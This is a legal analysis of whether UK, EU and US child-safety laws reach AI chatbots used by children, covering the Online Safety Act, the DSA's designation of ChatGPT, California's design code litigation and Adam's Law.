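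The law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* that a site or app is a user-to-user service if users can share a chatbot's output with one another. It is less clear how far this protects a child in a private conversation. Ofcom treats AI output as user-generated content once a user shares it on such a service, but the firm questions whether replies from a chatbot that the provider controls are regulated content that triggers the safety duties. Under section 35(5), any part of a service that a provider assesses must belong to a search engine or to the user-to-user side of the service. A provider could therefore argue that adding a share button makes it responsible for the conversations people share, but not for the private ones, where a child would probably spend more time.

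Web search matters more for the homework chatbot, which is a search service if it consults several websites to answer a question. Ofcom's guidance includes a hypothetical search engine that has no age checks, is publicly known to have child users and offers them educational benefits. Its provider answers "yes", and the homework chatbot's provider would probably have to do the same. The chatbot's provider would then owe the duties that apply to search services. Ofcom noted in July 2026 that these do not include highly effective age checks.

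If the homework chatbot answers only from its trained model and has no sharing function, its provider has no duties under these sections, even if every user is a child. Adding web search later would bring it into scope, and the provider would have three months to complete its first assessment.

This boundary is understandable in a law designed around social media and search engines, where the danger comes from other users or the open web, but it makes much less sense for chatbots. Dangerous dieting advice is just as harmful to a 13-year-old if the model generates it without searching the web.

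### What the government has proposed

In March 2026, two ministers described the Act's application to generative AI as "uneven" because it leaves out services that draw only on their own model and have no content-sharing function (Hanson and Levitt, *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, 2026). The government had already promised on 16 February to bring chatbot providers under the Act's illegal content duties, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026). One reason was that Ofcom could investigate the social network X over sexualised images created by xAI's chatbot, Grok, but could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way.

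The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which received Royal Assent on 29 April, then gave the government power to change the law by regulation, the law firm Osborne Clarke reported. According to another law firm, Wiggin, the power is in an amended section 216 of the Online Safety Act, and the 2026 Act also makes it an offence to create or supply a chatbot that produces certain prohibited content.

DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) announced a seven-week government consultation, opened on 8 December 2026, on how to use the power. The government asks which services the regulations should cover and what those services should have to do. Besides chatbots, it is considering generators of images, video and audio, and tools that act on a user's behalf. Providers of covered services would have to assess how likely their service is to produce illegal content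 and act to reduce that risk. The maximum fine would be the same as for other services under the Act.

The announcement often mentions children and families, but the duties it describes cover only illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent, and content that encourages suicide or self-harm. It does not propose to extend the children's access assessment, or the duties that follow a "yes", to standalone chatbots. The power itself may not allow that extension. Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* quotes the amendment as a power to change the Act "in relation to illegal AI-generated content", which would presumably exclude content that is legal but harmful to children.

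The difference matters for content that is generally legal but that the Act classes as harmful to children, such as material promoting eating disorders. If a chatbot searches the web and is likely to have child users, its provider would have duties to protect them from such content. Even after the proposed change, the provider of a standalone chatbot would have no such duties and no obligation under the Act to find out whether children use it.

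The government is also planning restrictions for under-16s under a separate power in section 214A. Ofcom says these would restrict social media services for that age group and limit high-risk features across a wider range of services. Its examples of such features are livestreaming and communicating with strangers, which a chatbot without other users cannot offer.

The chatbot consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government intends to lay regulations in Parliament later that year. Meanwhile, a standalone chatbot that processes personal data can still fall under the Children's code, because the code's scope does not depend on whether a service searches the web or lets users share content.

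## The EU Digital Services Act: platforms accessible to minors and services with 45 million users

Under both UK laws, the first question is whether children are likely to use a service. Article 28(1) of the EU's Digital Services Act instead protects minors on any "online platform" accessible to them, with an exemption for small companies. A separate set of rules covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, whatever the users' ages. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, came under the 45-million rules in August 2026 as a search engine, but Article 28(1) does not apply to search engines.

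### The three routes in Recital 71

An online platform, such as a social network or marketplace, stores information at its users' request and disseminates it to the public. If minors can access the platform, its provider must take appropriate and proportionate measures to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security.

Article 28 does not explain what "accessible to minors" means. The explanation is in Recital 71, part of the Act's preamble, which courts use to interpret the articles but which creates no duties of its own. In the final text from the Council of the European Union (2022), a platform can count as accessible to minors in three situations:

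- its terms allow minors to use it
- it is directed at minors, or minors are its predominant users
- its provider is "otherwise aware" that some of its users are minors.

A social network whose written terms admit anyone over 13 clearly counts as accessible to minors. The test of whether a service is directed at or predominantly used by minors combines intended audience with actual use, but the bar for actual use is high. "Predominantly" suggests a majority, so a platform where a third of the users are 15 would presumably not reach it. Most of the hard cases therefore depend on whether the provider is aware that it has users who are minors, which is a knowledge test. The recital's only example is a provider that already processes data revealing its users' ages for some other purpose, so lawmakers seem to have had in mind a company that already holds its users' birthdates.

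The awareness route is wider than the UK tests in one respect, because it doesn't require a "significant" number of children. Read literally, "some" minors could mean two 15-year-olds. But Article 19 exempts companies with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million, unless the Commission has designated their platform as very large. The ICO refused to give small firms a similar exemption from the Children's code.

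### How the Commission reads the routes

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on measures to ensure a high level of privacy* (2025), a provider cannot escape Article 28(1) just by banning minors in its terms. It also needs effective measures to keep them out, so a pornography site that merely states that users must be 18 still counts as accessible to minors.

The Commission's draft of May 2025, which the European Data Protection Board, or EDPB (2025), reproduced with comments in the margin, counted an adults-only site as accessible if people under 18 "in fact access" it. The final version counts it as accessible if the provider has no effective measures to stop them. Under the draft, a regulator would have needed evidence of children on the site, whereas now it can point to a weak barrier. The final test is close to the rule in section 35(2) of the UK's Online Safety Act.

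The Commission also took a broad view of awareness. It considers that a provider "can reasonably be expected to be aware" of minors in any of these situations:

- the platform is known to appeal to minors
- the provider offers services similar to those minors already use
- someone promotes the platform to minors
- research has identified minors among the users, whether the provider commissioned it or outsiders did it independently.

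The draft had said only that a provider "may be aware" of minors in such cases, and had not mentioned independent research. The EDPB, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, found the draft unclear about whether platforms had to find out how many children used them. The word "may" implied that they did not, but other passages told them to consider their "user base" and the "number and type of users". The EDPB asked the Commission to clarify. The Commission strengthened the wording on awareness and kept the passages about user numbers, but still did not say whether providers must count the children using their platforms.

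This reading brings the knowledge test very close to a likely-access test. A provider that has never asked anyone's age can be "aware" of minors because a university survey found them on its platform. The ICO also counts appeal, similar services, marketing and outside research as evidence. Suppose the homework chatbot added a public gallery for users' conversations that made it an online platform. Even if its provider had no data on anyone's age, the Commission could easily argue that it should have known minors were using the chatbot, because schoolchildren are known to like such tools and to use similar ones.

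Recital 71 refers to minors who already use a service, while the UK tests also cover children who are likely to use it. The EU also has no equivalent of the UK's children's access assessment. The Commission asks for a risk review at least once a year, which includes how likely minors are to access the service, but it addresses this request to providers whose platforms are already accessible to minors. A provider that believes it is out of scope therefore has little reason to carry out the review.

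It is also uncertain whether the Commission's reading is right. The Commission accepts that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret Article 28(1) authoritatively. It has committed to applying the guidelines in its own cases, but national regulators only "may" draw inspiration from them. The 5Rights Foundation, in its *Analysis of the Guidelines to Article 28.1 of the Digital Services Act* (2025), welcomes the guidelines as clarifying existing duties rather than creating new ones. A platform could reply that lawmakers wrote "aware", not "ought to be aware", and illustrated the word they chose with data that a company already holds.

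The Commission has a good answer to this, because the binding article uses the word "accessible", which normally describes whether minors can get in rather than what the provider knows about them. The recital says only that a platform "can be" considered accessible in the three situations, so the list may not be complete, and a recital cannot override the article it explains. But if "accessible" meant open to minors, nearly every platform without age checks would qualify, and listing the three situations would add little. The Court could reasonably rule either way on a platform whose only link to minors is that it resembles others they use.

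### Must a provider find out who is a minor?

Out of concern for privacy, lawmakers specified in Article 28(3) that complying with Article 28 does not oblige a provider to process additional personal data to assess whether a user is a minor. Recital 71 adds that Article 28(2)'s ban on showing minors advertisements based on profiling should not give platforms a reason to collect people's ages before letting them in. The ban has its own, stricter knowledge test and applies only when the provider is aware "with reasonable certainty" that the particular user is a minor.

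Under Article 28(3), providers need not process additional personal data to assess whether a user is a minor. This fits awkwardly with the Commission's guidelines. A platform without effective measures to keep minors out is likely to be in scope, and the Commission does not regard self-declaration as an appropriate way to check ages. Almost any better check uses some information about the user, so a provider may have to process additional personal data to get out of scope.

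Article 28(3) spares a provider from having to check users' ages, but the provider must still protect minors. Most platforms can do this without age checks. As under the Children's code, they can apply the protections to every user, and the Commission encourages them to do so. A craft forum, for example, could make all accounts private by default.

This doesn't work for a pornography or gambling site, which would have nothing left to offer. The Commission considers age verification appropriate for these sites and for any platform whose terms require users to be 18 because of risks to minors. An age limit that a company adopted to stay out of scope can therefore become a reason to verify its users' ages. The Commission favours methods in which an independent body confirms only that a user is over 18. The platform then learns very little, but a determined provider could still argue that the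 confirmation is "additional personal data", a question on which the Court also has the final say.

### How the Commission counts to 45 million

The threshold in Article 33 is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, or about 10% of the population. Lawmakers reasoned in Recital 76 that once a service reaches so many people, its risks can have a disproportionate effect on society. The Commission must adjust the number if the EU's population changes by 5% or more.

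A service that passes 45 million users takes on the extra duties only if the Commission designates it as a very large online platform or a very large online search engine. The duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the provider. Providers of online platforms and search engines must publish their user numbers at least every six months. The Commission can also use other information, in which case it gives the provider ten working days to comment. A company cannot avoid designation by not publishing a figure. If a service stays below the threshold for a full year, the Commission ends the designation.

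The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023) explains who counts as a user. On a platform, a user is anyone who sees or provides content, even without an account, including someone who browses a marketplace without buying anything. On a search engine, a user is someone who submits a query and sees the results. Providers should count each person once where possible, even if they use both a phone and a laptop, but the Commission says that the Act neither requires nor permits tracking people for this purpose. Providers may exclude bots if they are technically able to identify them. This guidance does not bind the Commission.

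A company that cannot track people can only estimate how many use its service. The DSA Observatory's *Average monthly active recipients in the DSA* discusses the worry that accurate figures would lead to more tracking, and calls on the Commission to publish a method. DuckDuckGo's *Digital Services Act (EU 2022/2065)* describes an alternative to tracking. The search company uses surveys to work out how many queries an average user makes, and applies this to an estimate of all queries from the EU. For its chatbot, Duck.ai, it counts only queries that involve a web search. Its June 2026 estimate was 0.6 million monthly users, with a margin of error of 618,000, about as large as the estimate itself. Such imprecision hardly matters for a service so far below the 45 million threshold, but it could matter a great deal for the gaming platform Roblox, which reported about 46.6 million users, according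 to Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* (2026).

Like Louisiana's threshold, the count does not depend on how many users are children. Minors become relevant only after designation, when risks to them are among those the provider has to assess.

### The designation of ChatGPT

OpenAI publishes a figure for "ChatGPT search", the chatbot's online search features, not for ChatGPT as a whole. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* reported 11.2 million monthly users as of October 2024 and 41.3 million over the six months to March 2025, just under the 45 million threshold. The news service Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms* reported 120.4 million by October 2025.

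Ten months later, on 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, along with Reddit and Roblox as very large online platforms. The latest user figure for ChatGPT search at that point was an average of 159.1 million for the six months to 31 March 2026, according to Search Engine Journal. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* has since reported 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September, more than four times the threshold.

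ChatGPT plainly had enough users from October 2025, so the delay had more to do with what kind of service it is. The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites with a query on any subject, and that returns results in any format. ChatGPT can do this, but it can also answer without searching. In February 2026, Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* reported the emerging view, as explained by a Commission source. The source said that ChatGPT was like a search engine because it could direct people to websites, but that the conclusion would have been different if it had been part of a social network, as the chatbot Grok is.

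In its decision, the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can respond to users' prompts, including by searching the web (Euronews, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, 2026). ChatGPT was the first generative AI service to come under these rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

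The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* suggests a reason the Commission did not label ChatGPT a platform. Platform law generally shields companies from liability for content their users supply. With that label, OpenAI might have argued that it merely hosted the chatbot's answers as other people's content. This motive is plausible, but the Commission did not give it in its announcement.

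### What a designated search engine owes to minors

ChatGPT's designation as a search engine matters for minors because Article 28(1) applies only to online platforms. ChatGPT instead falls under Articles 34 and 35. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

Article 34 requires the provider to assess the "systemic risks" of its service every year, and before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include harm to minors and to the rights of the child. The recitals give examples of what to consider, such as whether minors can easily understand how the service works and whether its design may encourage addictive behaviour. Article 35 then requires the provider to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it has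 found. These measures may include age verification and parental controls.

The table shows how the two sets of duties apply to imaginary services. In these examples, the chatbots search the web but do not publish their users' content, and no company is small enough for the exemption.

| Service | Must it protect minors under Article 28(1)? | Must it assess risks to minors under Articles 34 and 35? |
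|---|---|---|
| Social network with 5 million users, which admits teenagers | Yes | No |
| Social network with 60 million users, which admits teenagers | Yes | Yes, once designated |
| Chatbot with 40 million users, half of them minors | No | No |
| Chatbot with 60 million users, nearly all adults | No | Yes, once designated |

The chatbot with 20 million child users has neither duty. The homework chatbot, which is presumably much smaller, is in the same position.

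It's hard to say which set of duties is stronger. Article 28(1) requires a high level of protection, and the Commission has explained in detail what it expects. Under Articles 34 and 35, the provider first decides for itself which risks are serious and which measures are reasonable. But a very large service must also undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data, and it faces fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission warns very large services that following the guidelines on minors may not be enough to meet their extra duties.

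The guidelines contain some specific protections for minors concerning AI tools. The 5Rights Foundation notes that platforms should not switch these tools on automatically for minors, should clearly warn minors that they are interacting with AI, and should not use the tools to nudge them towards commercial content. These recommendations cover a chatbot inside a social network that is accessible to minors but not a standalone chatbot, even though the risks may be much the same.

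The rules on advertising leave another gap. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that OpenAI had announced advertisements in ChatGPT across Europe only weeks before the designation. OpenAI will have to include its advertising system in its risk assessment and publish a repository of advertisements. But Article 28(2), which bans showing minors advertisements based on profiling, again covers only online platforms. Data protection law may still restrict such advertising.

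Article 28 could still apply to ChatGPT by another route. In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue that ChatGPT is an online platform as well as a search engine because of its "custom GPTs". Paying users set up these versions of the chatbot with their own instructions and documents, and can list them publicly for any registered user to find. This looks a lot like publishing users' content. They argue that ordinary conversations do not qualify, because a user can share one through a link but nobody can find it in a public directory.

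If they are right, the number of people who use custom GPTs would not matter for Article 28(1), which has no 45-million threshold. OpenAI's best reply would be that the definition of an online platform excludes a minor feature that cannot work without the main service. It is debatable whether a public directory of custom chatbots is "minor", and neither side can cite usage figures, since Lorente and Gardhouse found that precise numbers were not available.

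### Does the designation cover chat without search?

ChatGPT searches the web for some prompts and answers others from what its model learned in training. A child might ask for this week's football results, which probably requires a search, and then for help with an essay or advice about a falling-out with a friend, which may not. The child may not know that the law could treat these questions differently.

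On the narrow view, the designation covers only ChatGPT's search function. The Next Web, drawing on reporting by Politico, says the Act should apply when a user asks ChatGPT to list the candidates in a local election, but may not apply to a discussion about whom to vote for. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said that ChatGPT is "much more than a search engine" and that the Act's strongest obligations do not cover the risks of the chatbot itself, including emotional dependency and manipulative or addictive design. These risks are among the main worries about children, and they arise mostly in conversation.

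Vermeulen and Lemoine think the Commission has more room to act. Article 34 covers risks from the design or functioning of a service "and its related systems", and they argue that the chat function could be a related system. Even if that argument fails, they think the risk assessment can examine how OpenAI designs and uses the model. This is persuasive in practical terms, because the same model writes answers with and without a search, and a change that makes it less manipulative in one case would probably do the same in the other. The legal case is less secure because, as they mention, the Commission designated Snapchat for its social networking and not for its messaging, which suggests that it can regulate one part of an app and leave another alone.

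Lorente and Gardhouse go further and argue that ChatGPT should count as a search engine even when it does not search, because people use it to find information and its training has compressed much of the internet into the model. In their view, its legal status should depend on this function and not on the technology behind it. They cite Recital 119 of the EU's AI Act, which supports a technology-neutral reading. But that recital describes a chatbot as a search engine "to the extent that" it performs searches of, in principle, all websites, which seems to support the narrow view more than theirs. The definition in the Digital Services Act also refers to searching websites, and a model does not do that when it answers from memory.

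The Commission could settle much of this by explaining what it designated. Its announcement names "ChatGPT", not "ChatGPT search", which slightly favours the wider view, but a press notice is weak evidence. The Next Web had not seen the full decision when it reported on the designation, and experts told Politico that OpenAI's exact duties were hard to know without it.

The same question affects how providers count their users. Lorente and Gardhouse would count everyone who uses ChatGPT, because search is available to all of them and the chatbot triggers it automatically. They cite an estimate that it searches for 46% of prompts. OpenAI counts only people who use the search features. The choice of method did not affect ChatGPT's designation, because its search users alone far exceeded 45 million. But a chatbot with 60 million users, of whom 40 million received an answer based on a web search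 in an average month, would reach the threshold only if all its users were counted. Its provider could also keep the count of search users down by having the model search less often.

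## American law: from actual knowledge to checking every user's age

For a long time, American law protected children online only when a company aimed a service at them or knew they were using it. COPPA, the federal children's privacy law of 1998, still works this way. In 2022 California adopted a law, modelled on the UK Children's code, that covers services children are likely to access. In 2026 it passed another that requires operators of some chatbots either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for children.

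### COPPA and the incentive not to know

A service's duties under COPPA depend on its audience. A service aimed mainly at children, such as a cartoon site for six-year-olds, must treat every visitor as a child. A "mixed audience" service is also directed to children, but they are not its primary audience. It may ask visitors their age and apply the law's protections only to those who say they are under 13. It does not have to check their answers, so COPPA gives self-declaration much more weight than the ICO or Ofcom does. The operator of any other service, known as a general-audience service, has duties only towards the children it actually knows about.

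Asking users their age can create expensive legal duties for a general-audience service. Suppose the homework chatbot has a million American users, of whom 30,000 are under 13. If the company asks everyone for a date of birth and half of those children answer honestly, it knows that 15,000 of its users are under 13 and needs their parents' consent to go on collecting their data. The other 15,000, who lied, get no protection. If the company only makes users tick a box to confirm that they are 18, it has almost no duties towards any of the 30,000.

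Actual knowledge also has to be about a particular child. A survey might show that 3% of the chatbot's users are under 13 without identifying them. The FTC could cite the survey as evidence that the service is directed to children, but that would be hard to argue for a chatbot like this one. The company could therefore have good evidence that children use its chatbot and still have no legal duties to them. Under a likely-access test, the same survey might be enough to make the law apply.

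A company can't avoid all knowledge of its users' ages, since a parent may complain, and companies that sell advertising have commercial reasons to learn about their users. But a company that avoids asking about age will usually have fewer duties than one that investigates.

### California's six indicators

The California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which the state legislature passed unanimously in 2022, protects everyone under 18. It applies to businesses whose online services are "likely to be accessed by children", and it defines that phrase with a list of indicators. As Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta*, sets out, a service is likely to be accessed by children if it is reasonable to expect this because:

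- the service is directed to children, as COPPA defines this
- reliable evidence about the audience shows that a significant number of children routinely use it
- it carries advertisements marketed to children
- it is the same as, or substantially similar to, a service that a significant number of children routinely use
- it has design elements known to interest children, such as games, cartoons, music or celebrities
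- the company's own research shows that children are a significant part of the audience.

A UK provider weighs factors like these together. In California any one of them is enough, according to Smith, who wrote for a panel of three federal appeal judges. The panel read the list this way partly because the indicator about similar services refers only to services that meet the audience-evidence indicator, so it would be pointless if a service had to meet all six. NetChoice, the trade association that challenged the Act, read the list the same way.

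This makes the test broader than the British one in some respects. A site with cartoons could be in scope even if hardly any children visited it, whereas the ICO would let its operator point to the lack of child users. But the Act covers only businesses that are fairly large or that trade heavily in personal data. The law firm Wiley Rein's *Injunction on California AADC Partially Vacated* (2026) lists three thresholds, of which a for-profit company has to meet only one: having revenue above $25 million (adjusted for inflation); buying, selling or sharing the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households; or earning more than half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. A small start-up may meet none of these, but the ICO would still apply its code to it.

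The homework chatbot has no cartoons and advertises to office workers. The company again does better on the internal-research indicator if it does no research. But an outside survey could satisfy the audience-evidence indicator, and the company would have trouble denying that its product resembles chatbots children are known to use. It would therefore gain little by not investigating.

As in the UK, "significant" has no fixed figure. Penalties can reach $2,500 per child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one.

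### Four years of litigation

NetChoice represents large technology companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix. It sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in 2022, before the Act took effect. In 2023 federal district judge Beth Labson Freeman blocked the entire Act with a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts while a case continues.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, lifted most of that injunction in 2024. The Supreme Court had just clarified, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, the test for a "facial" challenge, which attacks a law in general rather than as it applies to a particular company. The challenger must identify everything the law regulates, then show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the legitimate ones. The Ninth Circuit sent the case back for this analysis but kept the Act's impact assessment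 requirement blocked, because it raised the same problem for every covered business.

NetChoice returned to Freeman's court with the new argument that the likely-access test itself violated the First Amendment. Freeman agreed and blocked the whole Act again. NetChoice also claimed that federal law overrode the Act, citing COPPA and Section 230, which protects websites from liability for their users' content. Freeman did not accept these claims, partly because neither side had argued them in enough detail.

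On 12 March 2026, the same three appeal judges lifted most of the second injunction. Their ruling took formal effect on 3 April, and many of the Act's duties came into force, according to Wiley Rein.

| Part of the Act | Main objection | Position after the 2026 ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Likely-access test | Companies must judge their content to apply it | In force; back with the district court |
| Age estimation, or children's protections for everyone | It burdens speech and requires more data collection | In force; back with the district court |
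| High-privacy default settings | NetChoice did not challenge this part separately | In force |
| Impact assessments | They force companies to give opinions about harmful content | Blocked |
| Limits on using children's data | The wording is too vague | Blocked |
| Ban on "dark patterns", manipulative designs | The wording is too vague | Blocked |

The duties in force could still change. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted after the March ruling that NetChoice might renew its challenge, and that California had agreed to a temporary stay of enforcement when NetChoice did so before.

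### Objections to the coverage test

Under the First Amendment, a law that singles out speech because of its content must usually survive "strict scrutiny", which is very hard because the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. NetChoice argued that a company cannot tell whether children are likely to use its service without evaluating what it publishes. If so, the coverage test would make every duty in the Act depend on content, even a duty to use private default settings.

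California replied that the coverage test "does not regulate anything" and only identifies which businesses have duties. It added that children can use Lyft, Ticketmaster, Venmo and Peloton whether or not those services publish anything for them. The Ninth Circuit found this largely persuasive. To check how many of its users are children, a company looks at data about its visitors, which it often already has, rather than at its own content.

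The court accepted that the indicators about cartoons, celebrities and advertisements may require a company to look at content. But a company with a significant number of child users is covered anyway, so it never has to consider those indicators. So NetChoice had not shown that the test raised the same constitutional problem for every service.

Under this reasoning, a rule based on the actual audience's age is easier to defend in American courts as content-neutral than one based on whether content appeals to children. The Ninth Circuit contrasted the California test with laws in several other states that district courts had found to be based on content. Those laws generally distinguished social media from other services, such as news or shopping sites. Among the decisions NetChoice relied on, the court found only one that had considered a definition based on users' ages. That decision, a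 2024 ruling in Ohio, rejected the argument that such a definition was based on content.

NetChoice lost largely because it had not built a factual record about the huge variety of services the Act covers, so the decision is not a general approval of likely-access tests. The court conceded that building such a record might be "unrealistic", but said that anyone who challenges the whole law at once must accept that difficulty. A news site or social network could still challenge the Act as it applies to its own service, and might have a stronger case than NetChoice did.

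The court's vagueness ruling concerned the law's duties, not the phrase "significant number of children". British companies complained to the ICO that they could not know how many children were "significant". In America, a company could make a similar complaint as a constitutional argument, because a law must give fair notice of what it requires. California could reply that "significant" at least refers to something countable, unlike a child's "well-being".

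### Objections to the duties

The impact assessments had to cover the risk that a service would expose children to harmful material, and companies had to mitigate the risks they found. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment. NetChoice welcomed the ruling as a decision against turning private companies into "roving censors". The ACLU, a civil liberties group that often disagrees with technology companies about privacy, also supported it. But ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Cheers Ninth Circuit Decision to Block Content-Based Provisions* emphasised that privacy protections unrelated to content are often constitutional.

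The distinction matters for anyone hoping to copy British law. In the UK, a provider uses an impact assessment to work out both whether children use its service and what risks they face. California can keep the inquiry into whether children use a service, but so far it has not been able to keep the inquiry into risks in the form it chose.

The vagueness objections were about phrases such as "materially detrimental" and "best interests of children". California argued that their plain meaning was clear enough, citing examples such as using a child's information to connect her with an abuser or to recommend tobacco. The Ninth Circuit thought these examples were too easy. It was less obvious whether a company would break the law if its use of data led to lost sleep, distraction or hurt feelings. Since the rule referred to "a child", such effects on one unusually sensitive user might be enough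 to violate it.

A family court applies the "best interests" standard to one child after hearing the facts of her life, but a website would have to apply it in advance to every child who might visit. The court reviewing the Act found that the standard gave companies too little notice of what the Act prohibited, even though the best interests of the child is the first standard in the UK code.

*Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity*, by the privacy group EPIC, argues that California could repair these provisions without losing their substance. It notes that "best interests" appears only in the exceptions. For example, a company may not collect more data than it needs unless it has a compelling reason to think this is in children's best interests. California could delete that exception, which would make the limit on data collection stricter than the one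 NetChoice challenged. "Materially detrimental" would be harder to remove, because it is part of the prohibition itself.

The same "best interests" exception remains in the duty to set high-privacy defaults because NetChoice did not specifically challenge that duty. A company that wants a less private default must now rely on a phrase that the Ninth Circuit considered too vague elsewhere in the same Act.

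Holland & Knight warns that other states' design codes contain similar terms and could face new challenges, but EPIC says the more recent codes in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina avoid them. Both can be right, because the wording varies by state. Maryland's 2024 code, for instance, refers to the best interests of children.

The rulings have also encouraged supporters of these laws. In *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, Johnson (2026) sees the rulings as a guide for legislators. Johnson advises Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that backed California in the case. A state following this guide would probably cover services based on who uses them, avoid duties that depend on companies' opinions about content, and define harms more precisely.

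### Age checks after *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*

In June 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* that requires pornography sites to verify that visitors are adults, using government ID or a method based on transaction records. The Court applied a more lenient standard than strict scrutiny because it considered the burden on adults incidental to Texas's effort to keep minors away from material they have no right to see.

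California's design code requires a company to estimate children's ages with a level of certainty that fits the risks of its data practices, or to give all users the privacy protections meant for children. It doesn't require anyone to prove their age before reading a page. Freeman had blocked the age-estimation rule because she thought companies would have to collect sensitive information to follow it. The Ninth Circuit objected that she had not properly considered California's evidence of methods that need no extra data. A company that protected all users would not have to estimate ages and could still publish whatever it liked.

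NetChoice cited *Paxton* to show that age checks burden speech. The Ninth Circuit replied that the Supreme Court had been discussing verification as a condition of access, and had not considered the effects of age estimation in general. But the judges left NetChoice one promising argument, which the district court has to consider. If "data management practices" has the same meaning here as in the blocked impact assessments, estimating ages might also require companies to consider content.

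Critics worry that judges will extend *Paxton* well beyond pornography. *netchoice*, a collection of posts by Masnick and Gellis on the technology site Techdirt, describes a June 2026 ruling in which another federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, sided with Ohio over a law restricting minors' use of social media. The account is openly hostile to the decision, but the ruling suggests that states can win such cases even when the law isn't aimed at adult sites.

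*Paxton* applies much less naturally to a general-purpose chatbot than to a pornography site. Children have a right to read most of what a chatbot writes, and adults who have to prove their age may lose access to a wide range of lawful speech. A state that required age verification for chatbots would need to explain why *Paxton*'s lenient standard should apply.

California has also had some success defending SB 976, a 2024 law that restricts personalised social media feeds for minors. In 2025, the Ninth Circuit found NetChoice's challenge to the law's age checks premature, partly because platforms may be able to check ages in the background without asking users for anything. In August 2026, a judge refused to block the law, describing a personalised feed as a "mirror" of the user's own interests rather than free speech, according to *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc,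 2026). What happens to SB 976 also matters for chatbots, because California's newest chatbot law uses the same standard for checking ages.

### SB 243 and Adam's Law

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, gave minors extra protection only if the operator knew they were minors. The governor signed it in October 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB243*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. For users of all ages, operators must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a protocol for handling conversations about suicide and self-harm. For users they know to be minors, operators must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit content (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026).

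This gave operators the familiar reason not to ask about age. On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, or "Adam's Law", which replaces the provisions on known minors. An operator must now either determine each user's age or apply the children's protections to everyone. This requirement applies regardless of whether the operator meant to attract children or how many children use the service.

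#### Age signals from operating systems

For chatbots in an app, the user's age information will mostly come from the phone or computer. Another California law, the Digital Age Assurance Act, requires operating system providers to collect the user's age when someone sets up an account. When a user downloads and launches an app, its developer must request an age signal, which places the user in one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. The developer doesn't need to see the user's birthdate or passport.

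The law treats a developer that receives this signal as having actual knowledge of the user's age range. Developers must request the signal, so they lose much of the benefit of not asking about age. A company that receives an "under 13" signal would also find it hard to claim ignorance under COPPA.

The weakness of the Digital Age Assurance Act, as California passed it in 2025, is that nobody has to check the user's age. Whoever sets up the account must state it to the operating system. That is still self-declaration, although a parent setting up a child's phone has less reason to lie than the child does. If a child borrows an adult's tablet, the age signal will be wrong.

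When an operator has no usable signal, especially if someone opens the chatbot in a web browser, it must meet the standard in SB 976, which requires a company to have "reasonably determined that the user is not a minor". Eichen and Leong explain that the attorney general proposed detailed rules in May 2026 and expected to complete them by the end of the year. The rules would allow facial age estimation, government ID, and cryptographic methods that confirm whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else, but not self-declaration or age limits in the terms of service. A pupil might therefore have to scan her face to open a chatbot's website, even though she could use its app with an age that nobody had checked.

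#### What protecting everyone would involve

Operators can avoid checking ages by treating every user as a child, as they can under the design code. But the protections in Adam's Law are more intrusive than private default settings. The Act, as published by CalMatters (2026), requires operators to switch off notifications and the chatbot's long-term memory by default, and to limit users to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent may change a child's defaults. Operators must also take reasonable measures to prevent excessive flattery, simulated romance and claims to be conscious.

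If the homework chatbot's provider chose this option, an office worker would lose access after two hours unless the provider actually knew that she was an adult. Most providers will probably check ages instead. Providers that exclude children have far fewer duties, but they still have to check ages and publish how they do it.

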